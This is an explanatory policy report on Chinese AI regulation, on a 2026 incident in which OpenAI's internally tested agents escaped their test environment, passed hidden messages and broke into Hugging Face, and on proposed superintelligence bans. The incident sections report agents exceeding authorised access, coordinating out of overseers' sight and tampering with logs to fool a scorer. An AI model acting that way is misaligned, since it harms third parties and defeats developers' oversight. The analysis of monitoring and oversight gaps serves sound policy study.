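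The start-up then files its algorithm with the CAC. This requirement has covered recommendation algorithms since March 2022 and synthetic text, voices and images since January 2023, according to the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*. It applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, a category vague enough to include most public chatbots. Under the 2022 rules, providers have ten working days after launch to file, so filing alone does not amount to prior approval.

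The security assessment is more demanding. It is based mainly on a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which developed from a 2024 technical document, TC260-003. The 2024 document lists 31 risks under five headings: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones. Because of the last rule, the start-up can't pass by refusing to discuss Chinese history or politics at all.

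The start-up submits the results to the provincial office of the CAC as part of a separate filing for generative AI. The national CAC makes the final decision and publishes the name of each service that completes the process. If the start-up had built its chatbot on a model another company had already filed, it would have needed only a simpler registration with the provincial office.

Labelling rules in force since September 2025 also require a visible mark on AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The product must display the name of its model and its filing or registration number, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

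By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing and local offices had registered another 955 applications. At the end of 2025, the figures were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that these figures are not counts of models or companies, since one company can file several services.

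For a large company, filing works much like a licence. Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on iPhones, completed its filing on 8 July 2026, about 20 months after its American launch. etnet's *蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號* (2026) predicted that this would bring the features sooner to phones sold in mainland China. The regulator may not have caused all of the delay, but Apple could hardly have launched the features there without completing the filing.

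After launch, officials can inspect a service and require the provider to explain its training data and algorithms. If a provider breaks the rules, officials can issue a warning or order a correction, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The CAC can have access to a foreign service blocked if it doesn't comply. The first phase of a CAC campaign in 2026 dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). That is over six times the combined number of filed and registered products, so many small products probably reach users without going through the procedure.

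### Companion chatbots

If the start-up adds a virtual friend that remembers the user and messages her when she has been away, it comes under the measures on human-like interaction services, which took effect on 15 July 2026. The CAC published them on 10 April with four other bodies. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* lists these as the economic planning commission, the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator.

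The measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service and translation tools are exempt. Mondaq's *当AI成为“陪伴者”* warns that an "office assistant" could still be covered if it remembered employees' moods and built a relationship with them over many conversations.

Some of the prohibitions repeat older content rules, such as the ban on material that incites subversion, but others are new. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026) reports that the new ones bar providers from flattering users excessively, encouraging an emotional dependence that damages their real relationships, or manipulating them emotionally into unreasonable decisions. Providers must also include a way to leave the conversation and a procedure for users in crisis. Users must be able to delete their interaction data, according to SESEC,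 a European project that monitors Chinese standards.

Before it launches the companion, the start-up needs a further security assessment that covers risks such as self-harm and addiction. According to Mondaq, an assessment is also required if new technology causes a major change in the service, if the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, if it may threaten national security or the public interest, or if the CAC requests one.

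These duties require a different test from the one for an ordinary chatbot. Legal Daily observes that each message can be acceptable while the series as a whole is manipulative, so regulators have to examine the product's design and purpose. Testing for dependence would mean following users over weeks or months, because a sample of 1,000 answers would show very little about it. The provider holds the records, but it also earns money from users' attachment.

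The largest companies reacted before the measures took effect. ByteDance's Doubao, China's most popular chatbot, announced that it would close its custom persona feature on 15 July. Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao issued similar notices, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*. Users had created virtual girlfriends and boyfriends, unlicensed therapists and copies of pop idols.

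The companies changed products with huge audiences in the 96 days between publication and the deadline. But Doubao directed its users to a separate companion app, and Mondaq reports that several companies moved such features into dedicated apps to handle compliance in one place. The measures therefore pushed part of the business into dedicated products, which may be easier to supervise. Only one of the 133 services that completed the national filing in September and October was a human-like interaction service. The CAC's notice doesn't include the number of others that had applied.

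California had already passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025, though it is narrower than China's measures and does not require providers to seek approval before launch. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, nonetheless calls China's measures the world's first such framework.

### Loss of control, training and internal use

The Chinese AI safety documents that discuss loss of control are mostly non-binding. The most important, the AI Safety Governance Framework, is voluntary guidance that the standards committee TC260 first published in September 2024 and revised a year later. The first version warned that a future system might acquire resources, copy itself and try to take power from people. The second makes preventing loss of control a principle, recommends that people keep the ability to stop a system in an emergency, and warns that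 AI could assist with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

TC260-003 also told developers to be careful with systems that might deceive people or modify themselves, but it set no test for either ability. The AI article in the revised Cybersecurity Law, binding since January 2026, is similarly general. Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law, highlighting safe AI development* (2025) presents it as a framework of priorities for safety and development. The provision directs the state to strengthen risk monitoring but does not specify a level of risk at which a developer must stop.

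The binding rules rarely apply to a model before launch. The generative AI measures require lawful training data, but only for models used in services offered to the public. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* explains that the December 2025 draft of the rules on AI companions excluded companies' in-house use.

Ethics review is the main exception. The measures described in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* apply to AI "science and technology activities", which include research and development. China's general rules on science ethics, in force since December 2023, also require outside experts to re-examine certain projects, including highly autonomous decision systems for situations that carry safety or health risks. An internal model that designed its own successor might not fit that description, because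 its work would be research and the danger would be less immediate. A company's own ethics committee usually does the initial review, so outsiders may never see the project unless the committee recognises the risk.

| Rule | Does it reach training or internal use? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Only the training behind a public service | Yes |
| Human-like interaction measures, 2026 | Only training data for companion services | Yes |
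| AI ethics review measures, 2026 | Yes, through research and development | Yes |
| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law, 2026 | Only in general terms | Yes, but with no specific test for developers |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2025 | Yes | No |
| Draft export catalogue, October 2026 | No, only transfers abroad | Registration yes, licences not yet |

### New drafts in late 2026

On 16 October the Commerce Ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. Companies would need a licence to transfer the core technology of a large model abroad, including its weights and source code. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) gives three alternative thresholds: training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP, at least two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage.

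The compute threshold matches California's. No Chinese model had reached it by 20 October, and the largest had used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but four had more than two trillion parameters. Chinese models can have many parameters and still use relatively little training compute because many Chinese developers, short of advanced chips, build models that use only a small part of their parameters for each token. A model with two trillion parameters that used 50 billion for each token and trained on 30 trillion tokens would need 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute threshold.

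China's draft AI export controls are the closest its regulators have come to a rule on frontier models. A ministry spokesperson said the controls should prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The same article reports that the draft covers models trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could harm national security. If this is an additional requirement, the draft covers fewer models than ChinaTalk's account suggests.

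Companies already have to register such exports while the ministry finishes the list. Open-source technology that is already public would be exempt, and other open-source exports could get automatic licences. Developers therefore have a reason to publish large models before the final rule. Like the American controls on Fable, the draft does not restrict a developer's continued use of a dangerous model in its own country.

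A broader law may follow. In July the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, promised to speed up work on an AI law, and at a press conference on 3 November officials made the same promise about comprehensive legislation. On 26 November the National Data Administration published a draft on data for AI, with comments due by 6 December. Kangxin's *国家データ局、AI向けデータ利用のルール整備へ意見募集* (2026) describes the draft's purpose as promoting innovation through clearer rights over data, so the draft is unlikely to fill the gap on frontier risks.

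### Whether approval before launch could stop a dangerous model

The case for the Chinese system is that it already has powers many American proposals would have to create. If the CAC decided that no chatbot may help design a pathogen, it could add the relevant tests to the security assessment and refuse to complete a filing until the model passed. It would not need a legislative vote, and the companies already have staff who handle the procedure. The withdrawal of custom companions suggests that even ByteDance and Alibaba would comply quickly. The FRONTIER Act would need new officials and licensed verifiers before it could do anything similar.

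The opposing argument is that the system was built to control content and doesn't measure dangerous capabilities, which seems right about the current assessment. A 90% pass mark makes some sense for offensive or politically unwelcome answers, where officials can tolerate occasional failures, but not for instructions on making a nerve agent, where a single good answer may be enough. A refusal also shows only that the model declined that question as worded, not what it can do for someone who bypasses its safeguards or what it might do by itself with access to tools.

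Better tests could fix part of this, and the CAC could introduce them without waiting for the AI law. Like the EU's AI Office, it would then need a way to tell whether a model behaves the same when nobody is testing it.

Because the assessment happens only when a developer applies to launch a service, it could miss a laboratory that wanted superintelligence for its own research or for the state, a gap like the one in the EU's AI Act. To close this gap, the CAC would need a new law giving it authority over large training runs and internal use. It would then be regulating projects that other parts of the government may badly want to succeed.

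## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and who had power to act

A check before launch, such as China's, would have missed the research model that did most of the damage in the best-known AI safety incident of 2026, because OpenAI never meant to release it. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were looking for the answers to a hard test of hacking skill that OpenAI had set them, and nobody had told them to attack a real company.

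The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages. About 1,200 of them found this improvised message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

### What OpenAI knew, and when

The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report OpenAI published with it on 26 August.

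| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Work continued |
| 27 June | On-call responders traced suspicious activity to a hacking evaluation | They advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | They took it offline and rebuilt it; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
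| 11–13 July | Nothing of the break-in, which was under way | Evaluations continued |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Staff began to stop the evaluation |
| 20 July | Evidence linked the agents to Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and the public a day later |
| 23–25 July | The investigation was still going on | OpenAI shut down the research model and its close relatives |

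Hugging Face had meanwhile detected the intruders, shut them out and announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the breach had affected its own data.

The decision of 27 June looks the worst in hindsight. The responders knew that agents were using the evaluation to pass messages, and they could have ended it two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp what the messages meant, so what others in the company knew had not reached the people who needed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this among several warnings OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In fairness to the responders, an agent that probes a network during a hacking test can look much like one doing the test as intended.

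OpenAI has since reversed the default, so staff are now expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This is an improvement, but half an hour may be a long time for agents. In July, one agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then ran it after another agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger a fully automatic shutdown, which would remove people from the decision.

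No public authority could have overruled OpenAI at any point in the table. The European Commission could not restrict a model until 2 August. Export controls, which the Commerce Department had used against Anthropic in June, limit foreigners' access to a model, so OpenAI's American staff could have continued testing. California can seek fines but cannot halt a developer's work.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to keep a kill switch and have yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Its author, Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that he believes the bill would have covered this incident. A kill switch would probably have made little difference, because OpenAI could already turn the evaluation off and chose not to in June. An auditor might have helped more, by asking beforehand who had to act on a warning.

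### Who checked OpenAI's account

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the only detailed outside account. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and report that, apart from redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR had much less freedom over what it could publish in its later review of Anthropic.

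The restrictions limited what the investigators could examine. Wijk and colleagues say the investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, while a summary by Greenblatt says OpenAI set the period as 7 to 13 July. Both periods exclude the sightings in May. According to Mission Local, the investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company investigated and fixed the problem. The security company CrowdStrike checked some of OpenAI's findings, but its role was to assist OpenAI's lawyers. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of who knew what before the break-in.

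METR wants independent investigators to have deep access after such incidents so that they can find what caused the behaviour. They would examine, for example, whether a particular training run had rewarded the behaviour and whether the planned fix would work. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

### Whether anyone had to be told

California's SB 53 came closer than any other American law in force to requiring a report. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold".

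*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why he may be right. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require injury or worse. The fourth applies only if the model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, it does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and the episode shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

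- Deception was uncertain in July, when Arnold and Llerena wrote. The August investigation found that agents had tried to tamper with logs so that the test's scorer would accept their cheating. This is plainly deceptive, but fooling a scorer isn't quite the same as evading a monitor.
- KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, since OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking on a set task and not an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the statute's words better.
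- They consider the last condition the hardest to meet, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control, which helps the opposite case.

Snow's answer was defensible, but he gave it 16 days before either report came out. An official would need the details of an incident to decide whether the developer had to supply them, and the law offers no good solution to this. New York and Illinois define a reportable incident in the same words as California, so copying its law elsewhere would not have helped.

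An incident report under California law might have revealed little anyway. Arnold and Llerena note that the state laws require little more than a date and a short summary. SB 53 also exempts incident reports from California's public records law, as CounselStack's copy of the statute shows.

No federal law required a report either, but OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had contacted law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED.

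There is a stronger case that Europe's duty to report serious incidents applied. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI briefed the European Commission before the break-in became public. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act reaches.

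OpenAI filed a formal report under the European procedure about a German wiki for software developers, which its agents had turned into another message board. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, it filed none about an incident known as "RubyGems", although the Commission knew about it. The Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be to require a report.

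The wiki case also shows how long discovery can take when the victim is small. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. The agents used the wiki from 11 May to 2 July, but the public learned of it only in September, after four outside researchers had attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that the Commission would not say when it received OpenAI's report. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

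### The inquiries

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the break-in. His best option may be SB 53, which lets him enforce OpenAI's published safety framework. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking that framework when it released an earlier model. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, remarked on "how low the floor SB 53 sets", since a company can choose its own safety plan and change it when it likes. Bonta would have to find a specific promise that OpenAI broke in June or July, because poor judgement alone would not be enough.

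Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September, Axios reported. Members of Congress had earlier demanded records from the company, with little success according to Mission Local. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. Axios reported that the FTC's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

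Congress can compel testimony and pass laws. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. Neither has an obvious power to stop a dangerous test while it is running, and both take months to act.

### Models that only their developer uses

A developer's staff usually use a new model first, often with fewer safeguards than any customer will have. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise the computers around it during this hacking test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, so a regulator who tested only the public product would have seen the safer version.

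Before the incident, OpenAI used AI monitors to read the written reasoning of agents in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in this evaluation. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

Arnold and Llerena want reporting laws to focus less on release and more on these internal models. They expect the gap between internal and public models to grow if companies hold back models with dangerous uses or employ them to speed up their own research. A government that sees only public models would then be judging the technology by older models.

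Large developers must give California summaries of internal risk that cover "any assessment" they make, in the statutory wording quoted by Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report depends on an assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, a company gains by doing fewer or worse ones. They recommend requiring regular reports with minimum contents and letting an agency revise the list of reportable events. They also want states to be able to pass the information on, because some state laws restrict sharing and a state agency can do little about a threat to national security.

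### The companies' own frameworks

The rules that did operate in July and August were the companies' own. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI promises to halt further development of a "Critical" model until it has specified those safeguards.

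At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses models and makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. That arrangement suits a planned decision about a new model, but on 27 June whoever was on call had to decide.

The framework's description of Critical hacking ability includes carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. OpenAI's technical report says that its agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments". The two descriptions are uncomfortably similar, yet the model that OpenAI publicly linked to the Critical level in August was Astra, not the research model behind the break-in. Perhaps Hugging Face was not as well defended as the framework's description requires. But OpenAI decides which targets count as well defended, and it is also the company that would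 have to stop work if its model reached the Critical level. OpenAI is now rewriting its safety rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once made the firmer promise that Anthropic would pause if a model became too capable for the protections the company had ready. The policy matched levels of capability with levels of protection. Under version 2, from October 2024, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether the protections were adequate.

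Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports instead. A serious argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But the policy now lets Anthropic continue in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

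KQED cites an index in which the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. When a company weakens its promises, California also has less to enforce.

### The pauses

OpenAI paused training twice, though no law required it to. On 18 August it announced that it had suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes a shift of resources towards safety. OpenAI attributed the tighter safeguards partly to the break-in and partly to Astra's abilities.

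The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments. They got out in several ways, and OpenAI fixed the faults. Training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

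Both pauses are over. OpenAI announced the end of the second on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had published a review of OpenAI's internal systems. They had found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

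OpenAI deserves credit for the pauses, since it gave up valuable time. But OpenAI both set the conditions for ending them and judged that it had met those conditions.

### Proposals to slow down

By September more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for slower development. On 4 September Wiener and two other state legislators, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, asked the companies to agree on a common pace and let outsiders verify it (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026).

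Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it.

An embedded evaluator could have been useful on 27 June. METR's investigators arrived after the break-in, with an agreed list of things they would not examine. An evaluator already in the building might have heard about the alert and asked why the evaluation was still running. But access only allows an evaluator to ask, and the on-call staff could have given the same answer unless the evaluator could also tell a public authority or make the company stop. The evaluator would also need protection from being removed if the company found them troublesome.

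A stricter idea is to require a safety case before a large training run. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough under stated conditions. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms in Britain already have to produce one. The developer would have to persuade a reviewer before the run started, so the burden of proof would no longer fall on whoever wanted to stop it.

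OpenAI could probably have written a convincing safety case in April. It says it had tested and validated the environment the agents later escaped from, and a reviewer might well have accepted that. The safety case would have helped in late May, when staff saw agents using the internet without permission. This contradicted the case, so under a well-drafted rule OpenAI would have had to stop until it had a new one. Safety cases are harder to make for more capable models, because the developer must show that the model has no unknown way out. The agents in July used ways out that nobody had known about.

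OpenAI's proposal is narrower. In August it asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. It also wants stronger protection against models that get round a developer's internal controls, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports. These changes would fill the gap that the break-in exposed, but OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 two years earlier makes its proposal less admirable.

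### Whether this would entrench the leaders

Large companies can afford monitors, evaluators and safety cases, and they already employ the people who would write the standards. A smaller rival may have neither the money nor the staff, so when a market leader asks for regulation, people can reasonably suspect that it wants protection from competition.

The suspicion seems overdone for monitoring and safety cases, because a compute threshold could exempt smaller firms, as it does in the state laws. The leading firms would also bear most of the cost, because they train the most capable models most often. OpenAI reports that its own response caused significant expense and research delays.

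An agreement on pace is harder to defend. If the top five companies slow down together, the leader keeps its place and customers wait longer for better products. Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output. Legislators could address this objection by having a public authority set the pace using published safety criteria, applied equally to newcomers and OpenAI.

That would leave open what companies outside the agreement do. Wiener, who wants the leading companies to slow down, told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle" because anyone can already download capable models, many of them developed abroad. OpenAI expects other models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon. Slowing the leading companies would still give organisations like Hugging Face time to repair their systems first, but how much time depends on companies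 and countries that have not signed.

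## Proposals to prohibit superintelligence, by national law and by treaty

Slowing the leading companies would delay superintelligence but not prevent it. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, argues that a slowdown would therefore "do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". He runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments everywhere to prohibit superintelligence. His claim is a little too strong, because researchers could use the extra years to look for better ways to control a superintelligent system. But a slowdown helps only if they succeed before somebody builds one, while a ban wouldn't depend on their success.

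Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban on superintelligence for the United States, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced one in the British Parliament. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, set out a plan based largely on computing power in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, has drafted a treaty.

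| Proposal | Object | Authority | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence and, for a time, all advanced development | A new US Department of Artificial Intelligence | Prohibition, approval before release, prison |
| Sobel bill | Superintelligence and certain steps towards it | The British Home Secretary | Prohibition, inspection, prison |
| Aguirre's plan | Computing power, and systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent | National regulators, then an international agreement | Caps, licences, strict liability |
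| MIRI's draft treaty | Training runs, chips and research | A coalition led by the United States and China | Prohibition, inspection, action against violators |

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that the announcement referred to the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.

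If OpenAI were working on a successor to Astra when the bill became law, it would have to stop and wait for those rules. It would then have to submit a plan before resuming development and get final approval before releasing the model to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Officials would monitor the model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to bypass a shutdown command, and supervise their removal. If the model was superintelligent, they would supervise its destruction.

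A person who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution and loss of its charter. A company with billions in revenue can't treat dissolution as a running cost, as it can California's $1 million fine.

Trump told the United Nations in September that "We will only encourage superintelligence", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. A President who dislikes a regulator can usually weaken it by leaving its posts empty, but under this bill empty posts would keep the companies paused. He would therefore have a reason to open the department quickly and to staff it with people who would write lenient rules.

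The bill covers development, so it avoids the EU AI Act's uncertainty about models that never leave their developer. But it requires final approval before public deployment, so a company that kept a model for its own research might never have to seek that approval. The department would then have to rely on the development plan and its own monitoring.

Several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave it little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress. The Democratic victories in November improve its chances only a little, because it would face the same obstacles in the Senate and the White House as the FRONTIER Act.

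### Two definitions, applied to GPT-6 Astra

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition of superintelligence during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary they released on 3 September, describes a system whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Their 23 September press release, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints, describes one that "exceeds" human capabilities across "most domains".

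To see the difference, suppose the new department divided cognitive work into 20 domains and tested Astra in all of them. The scores in this table are invented.

| Astra compared with | Domains where it at least matches them | Domains where it beats them | 3 September wording | 23 September wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical adults | 18 | 15 | Banned | Banned |
| Typical professionals in each field | 14 | 8 | Probably banned | Legal |
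| The best people in each field | 6 | 2 | Arguable | Legal |

If Astra is compared with professionals, the change of wording decides whether it is legal or OpenAI's executives face prison. The comparison group matters just as much, and neither the summary nor the press release specifies one. Compared with typical adults, Astra would be illegal under both wordings in this example. The bill would then ban AGI as Genewein and colleagues define it, and no one would have to settle whether AGI has arrived. They define superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything, which is a much higher bar than any row of the table.

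The later wording is better because the earlier one would probably have covered chatbots that hundreds of millions of people already use, which the sponsors may not have intended. A press release issued the same day by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, referred to systems that surpass human intelligence.

The early summary also covered any system that people could "easily" modify to reach the threshold. The later press release doesn't include this phrase, but something like it would be useful. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the software around it, so without such wording a developer could stay legal by selling the model alone and leaving customers to add the software.

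Under both versions, the alternative test is whether a system could disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. Regulators can't safely test this directly, so they would have to infer it from separate skills such as hacking and persuasion, and they could easily disagree about how much of each a system would need. The early summary required only the ability to "undermine" the government, so a prosecutor might have argued that a model as good at hacking as Astra already met the test.

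The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call, and this less prominent provision could affect Astra more than either definition. The characteristics include the ability to deceive people, to modify their own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Any good language model can write a convincing lie, and a coding agent can often edit the software that runs it. Read literally, the ban would cover most frontier models, so narrowing the main definition would have made little practical difference. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and he hopes the technology will lead to medical breakthroughs. To avoid a broad pause, the department would need to set a minimum level for each precursor. For deception, that could be a model deceiving its own developers during a safety test.

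### Sobel's bill in Britain

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. ControlAI drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage British security because it can neutralise or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition doesn't mention human intelligence.

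This definition is closer to what people actually fear, and it would leave Astra legal unless someone showed that it could defeat the British state. It is also a poor guide for a developer, who can't find out whether a model meets it until the model is dangerous. The draft therefore regulates earlier steps:

- Computing power is a "precursor resource". Large providers must keep a register of who uses it, how much they use and, as far as the provider knows, what for.
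- Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology are "precursor skills" if a system can do them without meaningful human direction. Developers must take precautions, such as filtering training data, to avoid improving them.
- Automated AI research is a "precursor accelerant", and anyone who intentionally works on it commits an offence.

Suppose a laboratory in London trained a model to break into its clients' computers so that the clients could repair the weaknesses. The draft treats work designed to improve a precursor skill, such as hacking, as helping to develop superintelligence, an offence with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The laboratory couldn't use the benefits of the work as a defence. If it had meant only to improve the model's programming, and the model's hacking had improved as a side effect, a court would presume that the work carried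 a substantial risk, but the prosecution would still have to show that the laboratory had recklessly disregarded that risk.

A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For a company with a turnover of £40 billion, the maximum would be £4 billion, plus up to £5.5 million for each further day of the offence.

The ban on automated research has a loophole. The ban applies when an AI system shapes the aims or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage, so Anthropic's staff could avoid it by approving whatever Claude proposed. For precursor skills, the draft disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but it has no such rule for research. Human approval is likely to become perfunctory as models improve and their plans become harder to follow.

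The inspection powers are better designed. Inspectors could enter business premises, test a model there, and forbid the developer to watch the test or keep a copy of it, so the developer could not train its next model to pass. A model could still recognise on its own that it was being tested.

The Home Secretary would also have to prepare for the possibility that someone builds a superintelligence anyway, with plans for the armed forces, the intelligence services and the police. Under the draft's definition, however, a superintelligence can defeat these same bodies. The plans could help if officials acted while a system was still approaching that level. After that, officials could do little unless the system didn't resist.

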